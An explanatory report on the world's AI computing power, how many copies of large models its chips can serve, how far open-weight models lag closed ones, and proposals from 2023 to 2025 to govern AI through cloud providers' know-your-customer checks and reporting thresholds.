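AI is available over a network almost everywhere. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it used roughly half of its compute for inference. At the end of that year, it had about one H100e of inference compute for every 1,150 users. This is enough partly because most users are idle at any moment.

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 by late 2024, which a small business could easily afford. But hourly prices rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity. Almost no one could afford a leading training run even at $2 an hour, since renting 100,000 H100s for three months would cost more than $400 million.

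Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, and there are too few chips for everyone to have a share that could run a large model alone. Divided equally among the world's people, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would give each person about a four-hundredth of an H100, with roughly 0.2 gigabytes of fast memory. The two cards that trained AlexNet had 6 gigabytes between them. The growth of AI compute has put advanced AI within reach of a billion people because they share the hardware, but its owners and those who rent it from them decide who may use it. Because ownership is concentrated, some researchers have proposed regulating AI through cloud providers.

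The AI chip count excludes hardware such as phones, laptops and gaming cards, which fit the word "ubiquitous" better than AI chips do. These machines can run an advanced model only if the model is small enough.

### Limits to further growth

AI chip production depends on several suppliers that are hard to replace, and it can grow only as fast as the slowest of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, whoever designs them. It needs lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor. In late 2025 that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint, according to Epoch AI, and AI companies' demand for it also raised prices for phones, cars and game consoles.

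Over the past decade, AI developers also got more speed from chips by moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones. This leaves very little room for further cuts, so future gains in speed will have to come mainly from better chip designs and smaller transistors.

Electricity is a second constraint. AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Pilz and colleagues projected that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips and money would probably be available, but power would be the main obstacle. A company could avoid needing that much power at one site by spreading a training run across several.

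Money now looks like a tighter limit than it did earlier. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. In June, it found that capital spending by the five largest companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth in spending would depend on borrowing or other outside finance. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

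Sales of AI computing power cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. A dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing power each year, so spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 / 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach nearly $14 trillion in 2030, about 13 per cent of today's world output. The five large companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, which supports sales growth of about 2.2-fold. That pace would also become unaffordable within several years unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

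Forecasts for the next year or two are fairly firm because they rely on buildings under construction and signed contracts. The trend that Pilz and colleagues found, in which the leading system's performance grows 2.5-fold a year, has also held so far. Extended from Colossus in March 2025, it gives about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic by November 2026, and Colossus 2 had slightly more, roughly 1.1 × 10²¹. But this comparison covers only 20 months of a forecast that extends more than five years, and only the largest site.

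Even if spending stopped rising, the stock would keep growing for some time. If the trend since 2024 continues, companies will buy about 29 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to about 49 million. The same spending in 2027 would buy about 38 million more, increasing the total by nearly 80 per cent before subtracting chips that wear out.

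## Which computers can run an advanced model, and how many copies, 2023 to 2026

A computer can run a language model if it has enough memory for the weights and can read them quickly enough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, has a trillion weights and needs several data-centre chips. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month, fits on one gaming graphics card. A machine can run many copies of a model from one set of weights. Published estimates of how many copies AI chips could run range from several million to almost two billion.

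### Memory for the weights

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 500 GB at 4 bits each.

Engineers call this kind of compression quantisation. In a simple 4-bit version, a program replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 allowed values. Each small group of weights has its own scale factor, which fits the 16 values to the range of weights in that group. The scale factors take up some additional memory, and the rounding can make the model less accurate. Developers can limit the loss of accuracy by simulating the rounding during training.

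| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest hardware that holds the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model for phones | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 15.5 GB | One gaming card |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Three GB200 chips or seven H100s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 800 GB | Five GB200 chips or eleven H100s |
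| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Eight GB200 chips or eighteen H100s |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the best gaming card of 2025, has 32 GB of memory, according to Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026). The weights of Gemma 4 31B take up about half of that at 4 bits (15.5 GB), but do not fit at 16 bits. The card reads about 1.8 terabytes a second and must read all the weights for each token, so it could generate up to 115 tokens a second with the 4-bit model. A phone that reads 60 GB a second could generate about 30 tokens a second with the small model.

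Kimi K2.6 needs far less arithmetic than its size suggests, because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its weights belong to groups called experts, and a small part of the model picks a few of them for each token. Only 32 billion of its trillion weights are active for each token. At two operations per active weight, a token takes about 64 billion FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what it would take if every weight were active. The computer must still hold all the weights in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

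For a single user, however, using only some of the weights for each token does reduce how much the computer must read from memory. The active weights take up 16 GB at 4 bits each, so a workstation with more than 500 GB of ordinary memory, read at 400 GB a second, could write up to 25 tokens a second. One person can therefore run a trillion-weight model without data-centre chips, although the machine is expensive and would take a long time to process a long document.

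### Serving many conversations at once

A model first processes a request's whole input and stores intermediate results for every token. This step is limited mostly by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. The model then writes the answer, which is limited mostly by memory speed, because for each new token the chips have to read the weights and that conversation's stored results.

Epoch AI worked through both stages for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each conversation's stored results take up about 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token, and reading them takes half a microsecond. Adding a conversation therefore adds very little time at first. At about 870 conversations, arithmetic begins to limit the speed, and each additional conversation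 then slows the others down. With 25,000 input tokens, this happens at about 130 conversations.

Providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one reading of its weights. The large model keeps the predictions that match what it would have generated. Epoch AI estimated that this increases total output 1.6 to 2 times.

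Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of peak memory speed. With these corrections, a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second. Epoch AI considered 35 tokens a second the slowest speed users would accept. At that speed, a rack can run about 11,400 copies, or nearly 160 per chip. The fastest of the measured runs used much less hardware than a full rack, so the figure is partly an extrapolation.

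Using a model on shared machines costs much less than renting machines for a private copy. Eight H100s are enough to run Kimi K2.6, and renting them costs $24 an hour even at $3 per chip. In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for the same model, so a customer receiving 35 tokens a second without a break would pay about 50 cents an hour, plus a charge for input. Someone who needs one copy has little reason to rent the machines unless privacy or control over the model is worth the extra cost.

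### A formula for the number of copies

If arithmetic is the only limit, the number of copies that a set of chips can run is

copies = (chips × speed × utilisation) / (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy).

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Take a million H100e at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 20 per cent utilisation, and a model with 100 billion active weights that writes 50 tokens a second. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so

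(10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) / (2 × 10¹¹ × 50) = 4 × 10⁷,

or 40 million copies, 40 for each H100e.

Doubling any of the three quantities in the numerator doubles the result, and doubling either quantity in the denominator halves it. The quantities that outsiders know least about therefore matter most. The table changes one quantity at a time. It uses the relative error in Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips, the range of utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, and active weights from Kimi K2.6's 32 billion to 300 billion, Epoch AI's upper guess for GPT-5. The speeds range from 35 tokens a second to the 161 measured in a fast test on recent hardware.

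| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 100 billion | 300 billion to 32 billion | 13 to 125 million |
| Utilisation | 20% | 5% to 30% | 10 to 60 million |
| Tokens per second per copy | 50 | 161 to 35 | 12 to 57 million |
| H100e | 1 million | 0.72 to 1.26 million | 29 to 50 million |

Uncertainty about the model's size changes the estimated number of copies more than ninefold, while uncertainty about the number of chips changes it less than twofold. The same formula gives about 750,000 copies when every assumption is at its least favourable and about 340 million when every assumption is at its most favourable. Better counts of chips would do little to narrow this range unless companies also disclosed how large their models are and how efficiently they run them.

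### Where the formula goes wrong

In practice, running copies faster reduces their number by far more than the formula implies. The formula assumes that if copies run five times as fast, there can be one-fifth as many. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks from an industry benchmark in November. With 1,536 requests running at once, each received 31.9 tokens a second, and with five requests, each received 160.9. Speed rose fivefold while the number of requests fell by a factor of about 300, because the chips were reading the model's weights for only a handful of users.

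The first of those results adds up to 49,000 tokens a second, well below what Epoch AI calculated for an older rack running Kimi K2.6. A different model or longer requests could explain the difference. A figure for tokens per second means little unless the model and the length of the requests are known.

Memory can also limit the number of copies before arithmetic does. Suppose the model in the example has 2 trillion weights in total, stored at 4 bits each across 64 H100s. The weights take up 1,000 of the chips' 5,120 GB of memory, which leaves 1.6 GB for each of the 2,560 copies. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token, that is enough for about 46,000 tokens. But if every copy filled that space, each chip would have to read 3.2 terabytes of stored results a second, nearly its peak of 3.35, in addition to the weights. Forty copies per H100e is realistic only if most are working on short texts.

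A comparison with Epoch AI's more detailed calculation shows how large the error can be. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens a second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6. There were 3.4 million of these chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 8 million H100e. With 20 per cent utilisation and 35 tokens a second, the formula gives 1.4 billion copies. Dividing Epoch AI's totals by 35 gives much lower numbers:

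| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | World output, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The formula's result is too high by a factor of about 2.5 for short requests and 100 for very long ones, because it leaves out the work of processing the input and of reading long conversations back from memory. But the lowest figure may be too low, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. An agent that works through a task in many steps can often reuse results stored from earlier steps.

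In the 2024 dispute about whether a training cluster could run a million copies, one commenter assumed that each copy would need 1 per cent as much memory as the weights. With 128,000 tokens of context, a copy of Kimi K2.6 needs about 4.5 GB, or 0.9 per cent as much as the weights. With 8,000 tokens, it needs less than a tenth of that. The assumption was about right for agents on long tasks but much too high for ordinary chat.

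Counting in H100e also hides large differences between chips. A gigawatt of GB200 systems provides about 1.7 times as many H100e as a gigawatt of H100s. But in a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the kind of work that coding agents do, Nvidia reported that its GB300 racks produced 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as servers with eight H200s, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026), a Chinese news report. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. Nvidia had an interest in making its newer product look good, but a large gap is to be expected, because eight H200s have only about 1,100 GB of memory in total and a model of this size leaves little of it for conversations.

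### Published estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that the models could already do. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100s for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. That would produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day, depending on GPT-5's size. ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day implied around 20 trillion, and Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

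Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how many workers a given number of tokens equals. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output of 19 trillion tokens would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make the same output equal to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

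How many workers one copy equals depends on the measure. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces 3 million tokens a day. That equals about 13 people by thinking speed, but between 0.4 and 4 by the software tasks. Epoch AI noted that AI Impacts' method, which divides computing power by that of a brain, would have given OpenAI only about 100,000 workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

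Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. Working nonstop, they would put in as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

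These totals assume that every chip is installed and running agents. Companies also need chips for training, however, and Li and Bye acknowledge that data-centre construction could cause delays. They are also unsure whether there would be enough customers. If only a fifth of the computing power earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would probably fall long before companies sold that much computing power.

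An estimate based on revenue is much lower. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) put the number of "AI workers" in the world in early 2026 at 6.8 million, each working 40 hours a week and writing about 100 tokens a second. One of its methods was to divide AI companies' annual revenue, roughly $90 billion, by the cost of running one such worker. Together, these workers would average about 150 million tokens a second, less than a third of Epoch AI's lowest figure for what the newest chips could produce. The estimate is closer to the amount of AI work customers were paying for than to the amount the hardware could do.

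Running copies faster takes more computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projected that a leading company at the end of 2027 would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. They would use 6 per cent of the company's computing power, mostly on chips specialised for inference. At 500 words a second each, they would produce as much text as 19 million copies running at 35 tokens a second. Judging by the benchmark of Vera Rubin racks, ordinary AI chips would produce far less text in total if they ran fewer copies at the higher speed, so the forecast depends heavily on the specialised chips.

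*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), from the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates how many AI systems might come to look like candidates for moral concern. It counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, an ability to deal with a complex environment, an ability to learn, and general intelligence. One estimate is based on the likely demand for each use and another on trends in chips. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with a 95 per cent interval covering several orders of magnitude.

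Shiller uses yet another unit, counting a model that plays a hundred virtual friends as a hundred minds. If each friend is in use for half an hour a day, one copy running continuously could in principle serve 48 of them. This is one reason Shiller expected people's interest in such systems to limit their number more than computing power would. The same chips support many more virtual friends than agents that replace office workers, because the friends sit idle most of the day and the agents may run all the time.

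### How soon other machines catch up

Even someone whose hardware can hold a trillion weights can run only open-weight models. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of these were an average of four months behind the leading closed models on its index of general capability. The difference was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Bogaart and colleagues noted that the lag had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

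Measurements of particular skills have mostly found longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two such measurements, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another by Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Published | What the test measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
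| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyberattack and defence skills (AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyberattack and defence skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of such lags are imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.

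The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may not be real, because people who run private tests often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host's faulty setup can make an open model look worse than it is. The general lag is probably longer than four months, but there is little reason to think it is as long as a year.

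Open models used to take longer to catch up with closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, combined four benchmarks for each period and set the best score to 100. Meta's open Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024. DeepSeek V3 then matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI announced it.

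Open-weight models that perform near the top are far too large for a home computer, so the lag for consumer hardware has to be measured separately. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared leading models with those that fit on one RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost under $2,500. The best models that fit on the card performed about as well as the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. Small models can also store fewer facts, a weakness that may not show up in a reasoning test.

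Developers match GPT-5's scores on a gaming card by training a new, smaller model rather than by shrinking GPT-5 itself. They use better methods and often the outputs of larger models. The delay before consumer hardware can match an advanced model's scores therefore depends on continued progress in software and on developers continuing to release weights, so it could lengthen even while gaming cards get faster.

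### Access and performance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown separated two effects of making AI more efficient. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level with the hardware they have, and those with the most hardware reach the highest. If a capability takes 1,000 units of computing power and efficiency improves tenfold, someone with 100 units can now reach it, while someone with 1,000 units can do what would previously have taken 10,000.

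Pilz, Heim and Brown described this pattern for training, but it also applies to running a model. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year, so a task that cost $1,000 would cost about $77 a year later. Over the same period, the best closed models kept improving, and open-weight models remained months behind them.

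The access effect also applies to dangerous abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Closed models had probably reached similar skill half a year earlier, but GLM-5.3 can run on any suitable server without a company's consent.

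A count of machines that can run "advanced AI" therefore has to specify a level of ability and a date. For a fixed level of ability, the count jumps each time developers fit that ability into the memory of a more common kind of machine. It is small while the model needs a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, much larger once a gaming graphics card is enough, and larger again when phones can hold the model. For the best model of the day, the number of machines with enough memory grows only about as fast as the stock of AI chips, and may grow more slowly if models get bigger.

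The number of machines is also a poor guide to the number of users. The 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could be split into at most 1.4 million groups, each with its own set of Kimi K2.6's weights. The same chips, run as full racks, could serve up to 570 million copies. Spreading the chips among more owners would let more people control a machine but fewer people use the model.

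Epoch AI calculated that if the output of those chips were divided equally, every person on Earth would get between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month from a model the size of Kimi K2.6. Meta's employees were averaging roughly a million output tokens a day each. At that rate, one person's monthly share would last between a few hours and a week.

Equal shares are becoming less likely. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the proxies it found for demand were growing about tenfold a year. It put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, a range that overlaps with what the newest chips could supply. Anthropic had already cut some customers' quotas at busy times. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, Epoch AI expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The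 smaller models would soon match today's best, but the largest would be used for work such as programming, where customers can afford to pay more per token.

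## Proposals to govern AI through cloud providers, 2023 to 2025

Most companies that train large AI models rent at least some of their chips, so a cloud provider often knows about a large training run while it is still going on. From 2023, researchers and the US government proposed that providers should check who these customers are, keep records of the computing power they use and, in some cases, cut them off. The proposals suited the largest training runs but would have done much less about the use of finished models, which needs far fewer chips. The US government dropped the AI part of its plan before any rule took effect.

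### The case for starting with hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares chips with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs. Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip can do only a limited amount of work, and while one customer is using it, nobody else can.

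These proposals rely on four properties of AI hardware. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips is easy to detect, because it needs a large building, cooling equipment and tens of megawatts of power. Its owner can cut off a user's access. Regulators can count the chips and look up their speeds. The chips come from so few suppliers that a government could track them from the factory.

A finished model lacks most of these properties, since anyone who steals or downloads the weights can copy them and run them almost anywhere. A model can also do great harm with little use, since one that can design a dangerous pathogen has to do so only once. Sastry and colleagues therefore argued that rules on use would not be enough for the most dangerous models, and that governments should also regulate training, when the developer still needs a lot of hardware.

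"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) described three things governments could do with control over hardware. *Visibility* means finding out who is building what, for example by making providers report very large customers or by keeping an international register of AI chips. *Allocation* means steering chips to particular users, such as researchers working on public health or on defences against cyberattacks. *Enforcement* means stopping people who break the rules, usually by having a provider cut them off.

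Some of the ideas for enforcement were much more drastic, such as chips that would stop working unless a regulator renewed a digital licence, or large training runs that could start only after several parties had approved them with cryptographic signatures. The authors disagreed about which ideas were desirable, and they warned that an attacker might take over a remote off switch.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not which tenant is training a model inside it, so a government needs the cloud provider's help to find out.

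### What a cloud provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six of them about the data they collect.

| Information | What it can show | Does the provider have it? | How a customer might mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Who the customer is | Yes | False documents or a shell company |
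| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computation the customer can have done | Yes, for billing | Almost impossible |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes | Run the program less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | How much computation took place | Some providers collect it | Run the program less efficiently |
| Code, data and model | What the customer is training or running | Usually not | No need to |

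Large training runs have a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data among themselves in regular bursts and send little to the internet. Chips that serve a finished model constantly exchange data with users. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a program used measurements of this kind to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy.

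Identifying workloads would be harder in real data centres, because the researchers in such experiments mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5 per cent error rate could mean 50 false alarms for every 1,000 innocent customers. Heim and colleagues suggested asking large customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declarations with the measurements and investigating only where the two disagree.

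A customer's data, model and purpose stay hidden from the cloud provider. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs pathogens could use the same amount of power and produce the same network traffic. Providers promise not to look at customers' code, and many sell "confidential computing", in which part of the chip keeps code and data unreadable even to the provider. This feature could one day let a customer prove a single fact, such as that it ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

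Heim and colleagues gave cloud providers four roles: keeping records, enforcing rules, verifying customers' workloads, and securing model weights. Providers were readier for some of these than for others. They already keep records and can close a customer's account. Verifying the size of a workload looked feasible, but providers could not shut down one particular model without looking at the customer's code. Their security was probably good enough to protect model weights from opportunistic thieves, but not from hackers working for a state.

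These proposals rely on the cloud provider being independent of the developer. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in developers that rent from them. A provider that profits from a customer's progress has a reason to overlook a missing report. Heim and colleagues proposed whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and licences for providers. Because five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, many of the largest training runs would need these extra measures.

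### A know-your-customer scheme for computing power

Banks must establish who their customers are before serving them, and must report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first about the amount used to train GPT-4, and reviews it regularly.
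2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, converts them into operations and issues warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider checks its registration, its directors and its real owners, and asks what the computing power is for.
4. The provider reports customers that fit a high-risk profile. Warning signs include a place on a US trade blacklist, unexplained funding and a request for far more computing power than leading models need.
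5. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider ends its access.

Egan and Heim saw an advantage in regulating cloud providers over controlling chip sales, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after export. They also expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders that large usually go through a sales team, so the provider would know about them in advance.

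Banking history suggests that such duties work only if someone enforces them. US banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply in 1985, after the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a scheme for AI chips to cost far less, because it would cover a handful of customers at a few large companies.

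### How much hardware reaches the threshold

The best-known threshold, 10²⁶ operations, comes from a US executive order of October 2023. The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time.

An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 34 per cent utilisation, the share that Heim and colleagues assumed, 38,000 of them running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) give

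38,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁶.

Heim and colleagues put the number of chips at around 60,000, but at this speed that many would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and cross the threshold after 57 days.

The provider knows from its bills how many chips were used and for how long, but it may have to estimate utilisation. If it assumes 100 per cent, it gets an upper limit on the computing used, and the 38,000 chips appear to cross the threshold after 31 days instead of 90. The number of chips needed also depends on numerical precision. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so 19,000 chips would be enough.

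Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting this much computing power would cost at least $100 million. They based that figure on the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. Under the same assumptions, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million, or about $190 million at $2 per chip-hour, roughly the price in late 2024. An individual or an ordinary university laboratory could not afford any of these sums.

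By late 2026 Colossus 2, one of the largest data centres, could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about three days at 34 per cent utilisation.

A customer could also pass a threshold based on the total computing power it rents without using that much to train any one model. Egan and Heim noted that developers may use two to four times as much computing power on a project as on the final training run, because they experiment first. Such a scheme also needs to count use over a limited period, or every big customer will eventually pass the threshold.

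### Why a training threshold misses use

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is almost irrelevant to running a model, which takes little computation at a time. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips", and Kimi K2.6 fits on eight H100s. At 35 tokens a second and 64 billion operations per token, one copy of Kimi K2.6 would take 1.4 million years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A full rack of 72 newer chips, serving about 11,400 copies, would take 14 years, even counting the work of processing users' input.

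| Activity | Hardware | Operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model at the threshold | 38,000 H100s for 90 days | 10²⁶ | Just |
| Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Equivalent to at most 100 H100s for five weeks | Under 10²³ | No |
| Writing text with one copy of Kimi K2.6 for a year | Eight H100s | 7 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| Removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat | One GPU, for about $200 | Under 10²¹ | No |

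A customer who rents eight H100s for a week looks to the cloud provider like any other small business. A threshold that caught this customer would have to be at least 20,000 times lower, and would also cover a huge number of ordinary companies. When a model is hosted, the cloud provider can see the company hosting it but not the users.

A cumulative threshold would catch the largest hosts, since a thousand of those racks would pass 10²⁶ operations in about five days. The provider would learn that a company was running AI on a large scale, but not what its users were asking for. Egan and Heim left running models out of their scheme. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers might one day refuse to run an unlicensed model at scale, but they would have to know which model it was.

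Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that controls on hardware could not reliably reach small models or small numbers of copies. The 2023 order tried to address one such case with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but AlphaFold 2 still falls below it. The threshold also applied to training, so it would not have affected someone who downloaded a finished biological model.

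### The US executive order and the proposed cloud rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required US developers to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. It also directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks.

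Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, a foreign customer's training run was covered only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place in a single data centre with a fast network and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. A customer could therefore have avoided coverage by training for longer on a slower cluster. For example, a cluster of 38,000 H100s can reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but its peak speed is only about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

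On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, whether or not they trained AI, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any deal they knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks.

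The identity checks came from an earlier order, which President Trump had issued in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers. These hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could identify the attackers. The draft let the commerce secretary ban or restrict an account if its holder, or the country it was opened from, had a record of such attacks. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the draft gave nobody explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later.

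Unlike the researchers' scheme, the draft covered foreigners who rented even a single small server, but it did not cover American customers of any size.

Trade groups and think tanks objected. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about privacy, security and the effect on business. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal but argued the measures would be ineffective. Others asked Commerce to narrow the rule or drop the reports, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The law firm still expected a final rule that would impose new duties on providers.

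President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule. This removed the basis for requiring reports on AI training. The 2021 order still provided a basis for the identity checks, but AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the draft as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which used a copy of the document from March 2025. That September, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the department's agenda included a rule on the security of cloud computing products and services. This rule had a different title and was also only at the proposal stage.

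### Thresholds in the European Union and US states

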